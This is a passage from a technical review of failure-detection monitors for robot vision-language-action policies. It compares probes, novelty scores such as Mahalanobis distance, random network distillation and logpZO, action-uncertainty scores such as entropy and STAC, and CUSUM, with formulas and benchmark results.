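The researchers then name features from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active, and the same must hold on new rollouts. Their monitor, MIND, records whether each named feature is active, the fraction of recent time it was active and how often it switches on and off. A linear model turns this record into a failure score. The score is a weighted sum, so each concept's contribution to an alarm can be calculated exactly. If the policy is about to close the gripper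 while no feature for "gripper near the bowl" is active, the contributions point to a premature decision.

Restricting the monitor to named features reduced its accuracy only slightly, if at all. On three LIBERO suites with OpenVLA, its AUROC was 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92, compared with 1.00, 0.91 and 0.92 for a "dense" monitor that read the full activations. With π0.5, both monitors had an AUROC of 0.99. The named-feature monitor caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, while the dense monitor caught 95% with 6% false alarms.

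The explanations were less reliable. A language model turned each record into a short note, and the failure category in the note was right for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A fixed rule applied to the same records got 16 right. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the available concepts are too few to distinguish the types of failure. The result is hard to compare with VLA-TuG's because the categories and tests differ, but neither system can yet reliably identify the cause of a failure.

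### Alarms before the onset

The dense and sparse monitors differed more in timing. With OpenVLA, 29–38% of the dense monitor's alarms came before the failure onset on two of the three suites. For a version of the sparse monitor that combines three scores, the share was 7–21% across the suites. Ahmed and colleagues consider the lower share an advantage of their sparse monitor, because they take it to mean that the alarms respond to the failure itself and not to early differences between rollouts. But a developer would also want early alarms from a monitor that predicts failures.

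The full activations may contain signs of trouble that the named features miss. For example, the arm might approach the bowl at an angle that usually leads to a bad grasp, even though none of the named features describes that angle. Alternatively, the dense monitor may have learned a spurious cue. If the policy nearly always fails at one task, a monitor that recognises the task can raise an alarm at once and usually be right, without detecting anything about how the current attempt is going.

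The false-alarm rates don't show whether the monitors were predicting failure or recognising tasks that rarely succeed. The dense monitor flagged 2% and 7% of successful rollouts on those two suites, and the combined sparse monitor flagged 2% and 9%. Either explanation would produce early alarms with few false alarms. Both monitors learned only from the steps of failed rollouts after the onset, but they could still have learned to recognise the task, since it and the objects are still recognisable in those steps.

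The study sets the onset of failure at the last time the robot drops the object or at a deadline, whichever comes first. The deadline is the step by which 90% of successful rollouts had reached the first stage that the failed rollout never reaches. This onset can fall well after the first visible mistake, so some of the alarms counted as early may have come after that mistake.

A stricter test would compare failures and successes of the same task, from similar starting layouts and at the same elapsed time. The probe would then need information about the current attempt to tell them apart, because recognising the task wouldn't help. The tests of VLA-TuG on unseen tasks partly address this problem, because the probe can't have learned how often those tasks fail. The probe's early-detection score fell from 68 on familiar tasks to 39 on new skills, so a large part of the early signal was specific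 to the training tasks. The rest transferred, but it could still include general signs of a difficult scene, such as clutter.

### What a successful probe proves

If a probe works on new rollouts, the activations must contain information related to failure in a form that a small network can extract. The policy does not necessarily use that information or acquire it by learning to control a robot. Camera images and joint angles are inputs to the network, so some of what a probe reads may already have been present in them. In recordings from a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues decoded the robot's state well above chance even from the vision-language part of an untrained copy of π0.5.

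Park and colleagues argue that a VLA's activations contain more information about failure than the images alone. Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.71 for a vision-language model watching the camera images. But Hide-and-Seek was trained on failures of the same policy, while the vision-language model was only prompted. It would be fairer to compare Hide-and-Seek with an image-based detector trained on the same rollouts.

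Researchers can test whether a policy uses a feature by changing the feature and watching what the robot does. Ahmed and colleagues held single features at a high value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while other features held at comparably high values had almost no effect. In π0.5, however, raising a feature that accurately predicted movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ordinary probes trained on movement labels also pointed opposite to the direction in activation space that would have caused the movement. A probe can therefore predict accurately and still mislead researchers about how the policy works. The experiment tested movements, so it doesn't show whether either policy acts on any internal sign that it is failing.

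A monitor can be useful even if the policy doesn't use the signal, as long as the signal persists under new conditions. The tests on unseen tasks are evidence that it does, but only within one simulator and one policy at a time. *SAFE* had to train a separate probe for each of the two robots in SimplerEnv because they ran separately trained versions of the policy with different internal features. Further training can also change a policy's activations, and the old probe may then no longer fit. Retraining the probe takes seconds or minutes but requires new rollouts from the changed policy, including enough failures to learn from.

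## Distance from normal data, learned without failures

Training a probe takes failed rollouts, and many groups would rather not collect them. A failed attempt on a physical robot can break the object or the gripper, and someone usually has to reset the scene. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project that trained a failure classifier on about 2,000 recordings, which amounted to roughly two hours on a robot that could reset itself.

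Nobody can foresee every failure. Xu and colleagues ran one policy on a simple task, placing a square nut on a peg, and showed six different failures. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed on the peg at one of three wrong angles, or never left the table. A classifier trained on some of these failures may miss the others. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) write in *Robot-WATCHDOG* that listing every failure is infeasible outside controlled settings.

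Normal data is much easier to get than failure data because the policy itself learned from successful demonstrations. These methods therefore model the normal data and use some measure of distance from it as the failure score. They need failures only to test the monitor.

### Mahalanobis distance in the last layer

Suppose a network has only two features. In normal data, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Two new inputs produce the vectors (2, 2) and (2, −2). Both are a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the mean, and in both, each feature is two standard deviations from its own mean. But only (2, −2) breaks the usual pattern, because one feature is high while the other is low.

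The Mahalanobis distance takes the pattern into account through the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $D^2 = (x_1^2 - 1.6\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2)/0.36$, which is 4.4 for (2, 2) and 40 for (2, −2). If the features follow a normal distribution, about 11% of normal inputs have a larger $D^2$ than the first vector, and about two in a billion have a larger $D^2$ than the second. A score that ignored the correlation would be 8 for both vectors.

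Seligmann and colleagues apply this to the features just before a VLA's final layer, where there is one vector for each of the $H$ actions in a chunk. They run the policy once over its fine-tuning data and compute a separate mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ for each position $k$ in the chunk. The score at run time is

$$s_t = \max_{k} \; (f^*(o_t)_k - \mu_k)^\top (\Sigma_k + \lambda I)^{-1} (f^*(o_t)_k - \mu_k)$$

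The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix inverse stable. The score is a maximum, so one unusual vector is enough to raise it, whereas an average would dilute that vector among the normal ones.

The star in $f^*$ means that the features are computed with fixed noise. A flow-matching policy starts each chunk from random noise, so the same image produces different features at every query. The monitor instead uses the same noise chunk for every input and reads the features at the first flow step. A fixed chunk wouldn't work at later steps, because a half-finished chunk depends on the scene, and a fixed one would be abnormal for many scenes. The extra pass through the network can run in parallel with normal action generation. In recordings from physical robots, another distance score on π0.5's features did far worse without the fixed noise.

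In simulation, Seligmann and colleagues tested the score on LIBERO-Plus with π0.5 and X-VLA, a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged rollouts that failed. The distance score averaged 0.87 for X-VLA and 0.64 for π0.5. A score of consistency between successive action chunks did better on both, with 0.96 and 0.75. A random score would have an expected area equal to the policy's failure rate, so the figures can be compared between methods but not between the two policies. The distance score had a better trade-off between precision and early detection than the consistency score with X-VLA, but a worse one with π0.5.

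The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside user of a policy may not have.

### Random network distillation

FIPER, the monitor from Römer and colleagues, scores novelty without assuming any particular shape for the normal data. It uses two small networks. One, $g$, has random weights that never change. The other, $f_\theta$, learns to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on observations from successful rollouts. The outputs of $g$ mean nothing in themselves, but $f_\theta$ matches them well only near its training data, so the error indicates novelty:

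$$s(o_t) = \lVert f_\theta(o_t) - g(o_t) \rVert_2$$

Both networks take their input from the policy's frozen image encoder. In simulation, fifty successful rollouts per task were enough for training. FIPER then adds up the scores over a window of recent steps, because a policy can often handle a brief anomaly but not a long run of them.

Römer and colleagues tested single-task policies, not VLAs, and caused failures by changing the size, shape or position of objects and targets. In the three simulated tasks, the novelty score alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.59 for sorting blocks, 0.70 for stacking them and 0.55 for pushing a T-shaped object into place. On the pushing task, its correct alarms came on average 2% of the way through the rollout, which suggests that it flagged almost every rollout right at the start.

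### The logpZO score

FAIL-Detect, the system from Xu and colleagues, compares nine scores, and its best is a new one called logpZO. It uses flow matching, but in the opposite direction from a VLA's action expert, going from data to noise. The data here are observations $O$, which combine image features with the robot's state. During training, the system draws random noise $Z$ for each observation and teaches a network $f$ the direction from one to the other:

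$$f(O + s(Z - O),\, s) \approx Z - O, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

At run time, the network takes a single step from the new observation, $\hat{Z} = O + f(O, 0)$, and the score is $\lVert \hat{Z} \rVert^2$. The researchers expect a normal observation to land among ordinary noise samples and an abnormal one to land far outside them. Computing the likelihood of the observation itself instead would require an integral that is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

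This reasoning doesn't quite hold with only one step. The noise is independent of the observation, so the best prediction at $s = 0$ is the average of $Z - O$, which is $-O$. A perfectly trained network would therefore send every normal observation to zero rather than to a typical noise sample. The score is still useful because the network's error should grow on unfamiliar inputs, but relying on this error makes the score closely related to random network distillation.

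Xu and colleagues used four tasks from Robomimic, a simulated benchmark, again with single-task policies. They tested each task under normal conditions and with the camera shifted 10 centimetres upwards partway through. Across the 16 comparisons this gave with two accuracy measures, logpZO performed best in nine and random network distillation in two. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76%, which somewhat overstates what a developer could expect, since they would have to choose a score before knowing which performs best. They also noticed that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was closed, than on the images.

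### Modelling the motion of objects

RC-NF, which Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, designed as an add-on for VLAs, doesn't use the policy's features at all. A segmentation model outlines the relevant objects in the video, and the monitor samples points inside the outlines. It then estimates how probable the points' recent motion $x$ is, given the robot's state and the task, together written $c$. For this it uses a normalizing flow, an invertible network $f_c$ that maps normal motion onto a simple bell-shaped distribution $p_Z$:

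$$\log p(x \mid c) = \log p_Z(f_c(x) \mid c) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x} \right|$$

The second term corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses space around $x$. The anomaly score is $-\log p(x \mid c)$. Each task has its own centre in the simple distribution, so a motion that is normal for one task can be improbable for another.

Zhou and colleagues trained the flow on 50 demonstrations of each LIBERO-10 task. For testing, they built LIBERO-Anomaly-10, which injects three kinds of error into the same tasks. Either the gripper stays open when it should close, the object slips because its friction drops to zero, or the robot heads for the wrong compartment of a desk caddy. Every moment after the injection counts as abnormal. The table gives AUROC computed over individual moments.

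| Monitor | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| RC-NF without the robot's state | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| RC-NF without the task | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5, sampling the video once a second | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

The two reduced versions show where the signal comes from. When the gripper stays open, the object doesn't move, which is suspicious only given what the arm is doing. A move to the wrong compartment may look smooth, so the monitor needs information about the task to detect the error.

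These scores are high, but the benchmark favours the method because the errors are artificial, they occur in tasks the flow has already modelled, and the scenes contain nothing that is new but harmless. The results don't show how often RC-NF would flag a successful rollout in an unfamiliar kitchen. Rolland and colleagues provide some independent support for tracking objects. They compare the objects' paths and relative positions with those in demonstrations, and in recordings of physical robots their method beat several image-based scores, including logpZO. The method doesn't work for liquids or soft materials, which have no fixed set of objects to track.

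### Weaker results on new tasks

*SAFE* compared its probe with three of these distance scores, all computed on the VLA's last-layer features. Like the cosine distance in the previous section, they also used failed rollouts, so they weren't pure novelty scores. The table gives the average AUROC over the four simulated settings described earlier.

| Score | Tasks in the training set | Held-out tasks |
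|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Random network distillation | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| *SAFE*, MLP probe | 0.81 | 0.78 |

In SimplerEnv, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.53, which is close to chance. AUROC depends only on how rollouts are ranked, so the AUROC within a new task wouldn't change if the task raised every rollout's score by the same amount. The scores must therefore have become worse at separating failures from successes. A fixed threshold would suffer from both this poorer ranking and any general rise in scores.

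Scores fitted only to successes can also become unreliable when the task stays the same. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested two such scores with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with controlled changes. With the objects in new positions, random network distillation had an AUROC of 0.82 on the Spatial suite, 0.86 on Goal and 0.60 on Object. A simpler score, the distance to the nearest cluster of normal features, had 0.78, 0.65 and 0.37. An AUROC of 0.37 means that successful rollouts usually received higher novelty scores than failed ones.

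### Is novelty a reason for an alarm?

The main objection to all these scores can be set out in four steps:

1. A distance score rises when the input differs from normal data, whether or not the policy can handle the difference.
2. People want generalist policies precisely for new instructions, objects and rooms, so such differences will be common in ordinary use.
3. The policy succeeds in many of these new situations.
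4. An alarm based on novelty alone will therefore interrupt many rollouts that would have succeeded.

Even the developers of these monitors largely accept that novelty-based detection is insufficient. Seligmann and colleagues say so, and Römer and colleagues make the same point about FIPER's novelty score. In the box-closing test by Agia and colleagues, for example, three such monitors flagged every success with an unfamiliar box.

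The effect of novelty on success also depends on the kind of change. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, altered OpenVLA's camera images on five LIBERO-10 tasks. A black rectangle over part of the image cut success from 57% to 17%, while a colour shift led to no failures in 100 rollouts. It is odd that OpenVLA did far better with the colour shift than on unaltered images, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

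Novelty is still some evidence of failure. At the success rates that *SAFE* cites, an alarm on every attempt at a new task would be right 40–70% of the time, compared with 10–20% for an alarm on every attempt at a familiar task. But such an alarm can't separate successful attempts at a new task from failed ones, so acting on it would also stop every attempt that would have succeeded.

Measuring novelty in the policy's own features, rather than in pixels, seems to only partly prevent false alarms on harmless changes. If a policy has learned that the colour of a cup doesn't matter, its features for a red cup and a blue cup may be nearly the same, so the distance stays small even though the pixels differ. Römer and colleagues found that their novelty score was lower, on average, for successes under changed conditions than for failures under familiar ones. But the scores for the two groups may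 still overlap a lot, and a clustering score on the same features flagged 76% of successful rollouts. The scores in the *SAFE* comparison also used the policy's features, and they still performed worse on new tasks.

A second response to the objection is to combine the distance with a signal from the actions. FIPER raises an alarm only if the observations are novel and the sampled actions are widely spread, so a strange scene doesn't trigger an alarm when the sampled actions agree. Across three simulated and two physical tasks, this rule caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. With the same type of threshold, raising an alarm on either signal caught all the failures but flagged 95% of the successes. However, requiring both signals misses failures in which the policy is confidently wrong.

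Seligmann and colleagues designed VLA-FAIL to raise an alarm when either signal crosses its own separately calibrated threshold, so that it catches failures that show up in only one. This is sensible for coverage, but a harmless new scene can still set off the alarm. On LIBERO-Plus, the combination scored 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5. That was better than the distance score alone but no better than the action signal alone, so the distance score added little to accuracy there.

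*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced FIPER's five tasks and found that a clock with no sensor input matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of them. Some of the apparent benefit of combining the signals may therefore come from the length of the rollouts.

A monitor can also keep the novelty score but change what it triggers. *VLA-Scope* (2026) separates detecting a changed input from predicting failure, and uses the first as context for the second. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) adds a reasoning step when a situation is partly novel and declines to act only in more extreme cases. A false alarm then uses some computing time instead of stopping a task the robot would have finished, provided that the extra reasoning doesn't turn a good plan into a bad one.

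## Uncertainty and inconsistency in the actions

A distance score rises in an unfamiliar kitchen even if the policy works well there. Scores computed from the actions avoid some of these false alarms because they stay low as long as the policy still plans a clean grasp. They are based on the idea that a policy's actions often become uncertain or inconsistent before it fails. This may appear as a flat distribution over action tokens, sampled action chunks that differ from one another, successive chunks that conflict, or a curved path from noise to action.

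### Token probability and entropy

OpenVLA computes a probability for each of 256 bins for every number in an action, so a measure of uncertainty costs almost nothing extra. The usual one is entropy. For the number $d$ at step $t$, with probability $p_{t,d}(v)$ on bin $v$, it is

$$H_{t,d} = -\sum_{v} p_{t,d}(v) \log p_{t,d}(v)$$

This is 0 if one bin has all the probability, and about 5.5 if all 256 bins are equally likely.

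The simplest rollout score is the average of $H_{t,d}$ over all steps and all seven numbers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it with OpenVLA in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* and found that it did slightly worse than chance on LIBERO-10. They call the problem the "averaging trap". Suppose a failed rollout of 400 steps has an entropy of 1.0 at every step except for 20 around a botched grasp, where it is 4.0. Its average is 1.15, so a successful rollout with a steady entropy of 1.2 would get the higher uncertainty score.

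Their remedy is to average over a short window of $w$ steps and keep the highest window. With $e_t$ as the mean entropy of the seven numbers at step $t$, the score is

$$S = \max_t \; \frac{1}{w} \sum_{k=t}^{t+w-1} e_k$$

With a window of 50 steps, the failed rollout in the example scores (30 × 1.0 + 20 × 4.0) / 50 = 2.2, and the successful one still scores 1.2. Tang and colleagues found that the simpler method of taking the highest single step did worse than the plain average, because successful rollouts also contain brief, harmless spikes. Windows of 50 to 90 steps, or 2.5 to 4.5 seconds of movement, worked best on LIBERO-10, so a short spike may take a while to raise the score.

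They also tried two refinements. One gives more weight to entropy at steps where a command changes sign, since shaking often precedes failure. The other uses half of the rollouts to tune the window, this weight and a separate weight for each of the seven numbers. The table gives AUROC on the other half.

| LIBERO suite | Plain average | Highest window | With sign changes weighted | With all weights tuned |
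|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Object | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Goal | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Most of the gain comes from the window. The case for weighting sign changes looks weak, because tuning on the Object and Goal suites produced the opposite of the intended scheme, with a weight of 0.05 for steps with a sign change and 0.95 for steps without one. The tuned gripper weights, which reached the maximum allowed value in all four suites, make more sense because many failures happen while the robot is grasping or releasing something.

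Rollout length is a bigger problem for the windowed score. Failed rollouts in LIBERO last longer than successful ones, so they contain more windows, and the maximum over more windows tends to be higher even if the entropy is no different. The plain average is not inflated in this way. Tang and colleagues report no correction for this. *SAFE* equalised the lengths, and its token scores for OpenVLA were between 0.50 and 0.54 on unseen tasks. But those scores used single steps or running totals, so it is unclear how much of the window's benefit would remain after the correction.

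### Disagreement among sampled chunks

π0 has no action tokens, but it starts each chunk from random noise, so a monitor can draw several chunks from the same observation and measure how much they differ. The most direct measure is the total variance, which adds up the variances of all the numbers in the chunk.

Variance is a misleading measure of uncertainty when a task has two good solutions. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and four sampled action chunks put the gripper at −10, −10, +10 and +10 centimetres from the centre line. The variance is 100 cm². An uncertain policy that produces −6, −2, +2 and +6, with some samples heading straight into the obstacle, has a variance of only 20 cm². Entropy ranks the two policies correctly. If the positions are sorted into bins 4 centimetres wide, the first policy's samples fill two bins equally, so their entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.69$.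 The uncertain policy's samples fill four bins equally and have a higher entropy of $\ln 4 = 1.39$.

FIPER, the monitor from Römer and colleagues, uses this idea in its action-chunk entropy. The policy draws $B$ chunks of length $H$ from one observation, and the score is

$$s_{\text{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat{E}\big(a^{(1)}_{t+i|t}, \dots, a^{(B)}_{t+i|t}\big)$$

Here $a^{(j)}_{t+i|t}$ is the action that chunk $j$ proposes for step $t+i$, and $\hat{E}$ is the entropy after binning each dimension of the gripper's position. The sum treats every future step separately because binning whole chunks would require too many samples. FIPER then adds up the scores from recent queries. The score is still higher when the policy has two good plans than when it has one, so the method depends on a threshold from successful rollouts that include such choices.

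In simulation, the entropy score had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 for sorting blocks, 0.73 for stacking them and 0.71 for pushing the T-shaped object. STAC, a measure of disagreement between successive action chunks that is described below, scored 0.48, 0.66 and 0.71 respectively. All the policies were single-task. Entropy should help most in sorting and stacking, because those tasks can be done in many valid orders.

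Drawing several action samples per query slows a VLA down. If the slowdowns that *SAFE* measured for ten samples on an RTX 3090 (about 1.5 times for π0 and 2.2 times for π0-FAST) held on other hardware, a π0 query would take about 110 milliseconds, which still leaves time before the next one. A π0-FAST query would take roughly 1.7 seconds, too slow if the robot needs a new chunk every half second or so. Seligmann and colleagues used 32 samples for the sampling methods they compared and had to run them on recorded rollouts because they were too slow for live use. The delay also makes the robot act on older images, so it can drift into situations it would otherwise have avoided.

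A developer who samples several action chunks can also use them to choose a better action. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) trains a small network to predict a high quantile of the distance between a sampled chunk and what a human demonstrator did in the same situation. At a quantile level of 0.9, for example, training penalizes an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the true distance should exceed the prediction only about one time in ten. A calibration step then adds a constant to the prediction to give an upper bound that holds with a chosen probability on data like the calibration data. The robot executes the chunk with the lowest bound.

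The constant is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one ranks first. The ranking also can't show that all the candidates are bad, and SentryVLA pauses the robot only when a separate distance score on the policy's hidden state crosses a threshold. Using the demonstrator as the reference also brings back the problem of two good plans, because a good plan to go right counts as a large deviation if the demonstrator went left.

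### Disagreement between successive chunks

Sentinel, from Agia and colleagues, checks whether successive chunks agree where they overlap, with a measure called STAC. Comparing one chunk with the next would mix up real contradictions with random sampling, since a policy with two good plans may happen to draw "left" and then "right". STAC therefore draws a batch at each query and compares the distributions:

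$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\big(\bar{\pi}_{ik},\, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\big), \qquad t = jk$$

The robot executes $k$ actions per query. Over the time steps that both batches cover, the earlier batch's distribution is $\bar{\pi}_{ik}$ and the later batch's is $\tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}$. One choice for the distance $\hat{D}$ is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of samples within each batch with the similarity of samples across the two. This distance is close to zero if both batches are half "left" and half "right", and large if the first is all "left" and the second all "right".

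In the box-closing test with unfamiliar boxes, STAC caught 99% of the failures and flagged only 7% of the successes, while three novelty monitors flagged every success. On the task of pushing a T-shaped object, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. Römer and colleagues reused that task's test data and got only 0.71 for STAC. One likely reason is that they summed the scores over a limited window, while Agia and colleagues summed over the whole rollout. Römer and colleagues found that summing over the whole rollout helped most on tasks where failures last much longer than successes, so some of STAC's original accuracy may reflect rollout length.

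They also point out a weakness in STAC. When a policy settles on one of two options, its distribution changes from half "left" and half "right" to all "left". STAC counts this change as inconsistency, although it is not a fault in the policy.

Seligmann and colleagues use a cheaper version in VLA-FAIL that needs only the chunks the policy generates anyway. Let $R$ be the number of executed actions, $a^{t-1}$ the previous chunk and $a^t$ the new one. For each of $D$ position coordinates, the score takes the average difference over the $H-R$ shared moments and divides it by a measure of speed $v_d^t$:

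$$\hat{s}_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{1}{v_d^t} \cdot \frac{1}{H-R} \sum_{i=1}^{H-R} \big| a^{t-1}_{R+i,d} - a^{t}_{i,d} \big|$$

The speed is the difference between the highest and lowest positions that the new chunk predicts over the shared moments, so a one-centimetre mismatch counts for more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. A minimum speed is set so that a nearly motionless arm doesn't produce huge scores.

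Here is an invented example with one coordinate, in centimetres, and three shared moments.

| | Positions | Average difference | Speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the previous chunk | 10, 12, 14 | | | |
| New chunk that agrees | 10, 13, 15 | 0.67 | 5 | 0.13 |
| New chunk that turns back | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

A policy may turn back once for a good reason, so the monitor smooths the score with $s_t = 0.9\, s_{t-1} + 0.1\, \hat{s}_t$. Starting from 0.13, one reversal raises the smoothed score only to 0.27. If every new chunk contradicts the last one by the same amount, the score then rises to 0.39, 0.50 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.55, the alarm goes off at the fourth contradiction. Seligmann and colleagues report that good detection required strong smoothing, even though it delays the alarm.

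All of VLA-FAIL, including its distance score, added only 1.3% to the time of a π0.5 query and 2.2% to that of an X-VLA query. The accuracy of its consistency score also varied less between the two policies than STAC's did. On LIBERO-Plus, STAC with 32 samples had a nearly perfect area under the precision-recall curve with X-VLA (1.00, against 0.96 for the consistency score), but with π0.5 it was the worst of all the methods (0.45, against 0.75 for the consistency score). Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the consistency score raises fewer false alarms when a policy chooses between plans, because it compares only chunks the robot used.

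Neither method works without overlap, which rules out OpenVLA and any robot that executes every chunk to the end.

### Results on unseen tasks

*SAFE* compared many of these scores on the same rollouts, cut to equal length. The table gives their AUROC on tasks outside the training set. "Surprise" is the negative logarithm of the emitted token's probability, and "STAC, one sample" compares single chunks instead of batches.

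| Score | Samples per query | OpenVLA, LIBERO | π0-FAST, LIBERO | π0, LIBERO | π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token surprise | 1 | 0.54 | 0.69 | | |
| Average token surprise | 1 | 0.52 | 0.58 | | |
| Highest token entropy | 1 | 0.53 | 0.63 | | |
| Average token entropy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | | |
| Total variance | 10 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Variance of translation | 10 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
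| Variance of rotation | 10 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Variance of gripper command | 10 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Entropy of clustered samples | 10 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| STAC | 10 | | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| STAC, one sample | 1 | | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Sampling clearly does better than the token scores on OpenVLA, though its score of 0.65 is still poor. The evidence for using entropy instead of variance is mixed. The entropy of the clustered samples did better than total variance with π0-FAST and in SimplerEnv, but worse with OpenVLA and π0.

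Total variance and gripper variance are almost identical in every column. The gripper command probably dominates the total because it jumps between open and closed, while the movement commands change by small amounts. With π0, translation variance was barely informative. Total variance therefore mostly measured whether the samples agreed on opening or closing the gripper, rather than uncertainty about the action as a whole.

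STAC did best with π0-FAST, whose typical failure on LIBERO was an arm flailing out of the camera's view. With π0 it was no better than chance, and the single-sample version did much better, which is odd because more samples should help. Ten samples may be too few to compare two distributions of long chunks. Agia and colleagues used 256, which is practical only for a much smaller policy. *SAFE* also used a fixed scale for how close two actions must be to count as similar, and that scale may not have suited π0.

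### The path from noise to action

*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty from the shape of the path that a flow-matching policy takes from noise to a finished action chunk. The method therefore needs no training or extra samples.

At every step, an ideally trained network points from the current half-finished chunk $A^\tau$ towards the average $m$ of all the finished chunks it could still become:

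$$v(A^\tau, \tau) = \frac{m(A^\tau, \tau) - A^\tau}{1-\tau}$$

Rao and colleagues prove that the velocity changes only when $m$ changes: $dv/d\tau = (dm/d\tau)/(1-\tau)$. If the observation allows only one chunk, $m$ is constant, so the path is a straight line at constant velocity. If going left and going right are both possible, $m$ starts between the two and shifts to one side as the chunk forms, which bends the path.

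Their score adds up the changes in velocity over the first $p$ steps and divides by the average speed:

$$\text{accel}_p = \frac{p \sum_{i=1}^{p-1} \lVert v_i - v_{i-1} \rVert}{\sum_{i=0}^{p-1} \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

If the velocity is (3, 0) at all three steps, the score is 0. If the last velocity is (0, 3) instead, the changes in velocity have magnitudes 0 and 4.24, and the score is 3 × 4.24 / 9 = 1.41. A straight path that speeds up or slows down also scores above zero, so the score isn't strictly a measure of curvature.

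To test whether the score tracks real disagreement, Rao and colleagues drew extra chunks and measured the largest distance between any two. Across 12 combinations of policy and benchmark, the rank correlation between the score and this distance was between 0.38 and 0.83. It was usually higher when they ignored the last steps, where numerical errors grow. A single path reveals spread only in the directions it travels, so it can miss two plans that differ in another direction. The proof also covers only ambiguity in what the policy learned to do. Paths also tend to bend sharply on unfamiliar inputs, but this was observed in trained networks and doesn't follow from the theory.

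### Accumulating weak evidence with CUSUM

The path score jumps now and then in successful rollouts, so a threshold on single values would raise many false alarms. Rao and colleagues feed it into a cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, a method from 1954 for noticing that a process has drifted from its normal level. At each query $t$, the test compares the score $z_t$ with a reference level, $x_t = z_t - (\mu_0 + k)$. Here $\mu_0$ is the average score in successful rollouts, and $k$ is a margin that absorbs ordinary variation. The test then updates a running sum that starts at zero:

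$$C_t = \max(C_{t-1} + x_t,\; 0)$$

Scores above $\mu_0 + k$ increase the sum and lower scores decrease it, but the sum never goes below zero, so a long run of low scores can't build up a negative total that would delay detection of a later failure.

With $\mu_0 = 1.0$, $k = 0.2$ and an alarm threshold of 1.5, the scores 1.0, 1.9, 0.8 and 1.1 give sums of 0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, so the effect of the isolated spike fades. If the score then stays at 1.6, the sum grows by 0.4 at each query, to 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. The alarm goes off at the fourth of these queries, even though 1.6 is lower than the earlier spike of 1.9.

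Rao and colleagues ran the same test on several monitors, with the threshold set for 10% false alarms. The table shows the share of failures each monitor caught in simulation. RoboCasa is a benchmark of kitchen tasks, and SmolVLA and VLA-JEPA are two other flow-matching VLAs.

| Policy and benchmark | Path score | Action-chunk entropy | STAC | Probe from *SAFE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
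| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| GR00T, LIBERO | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| VLA-JEPA, LIBERO | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| SmolVLA, RoboCasa | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| VLA-JEPA, RoboCasa | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

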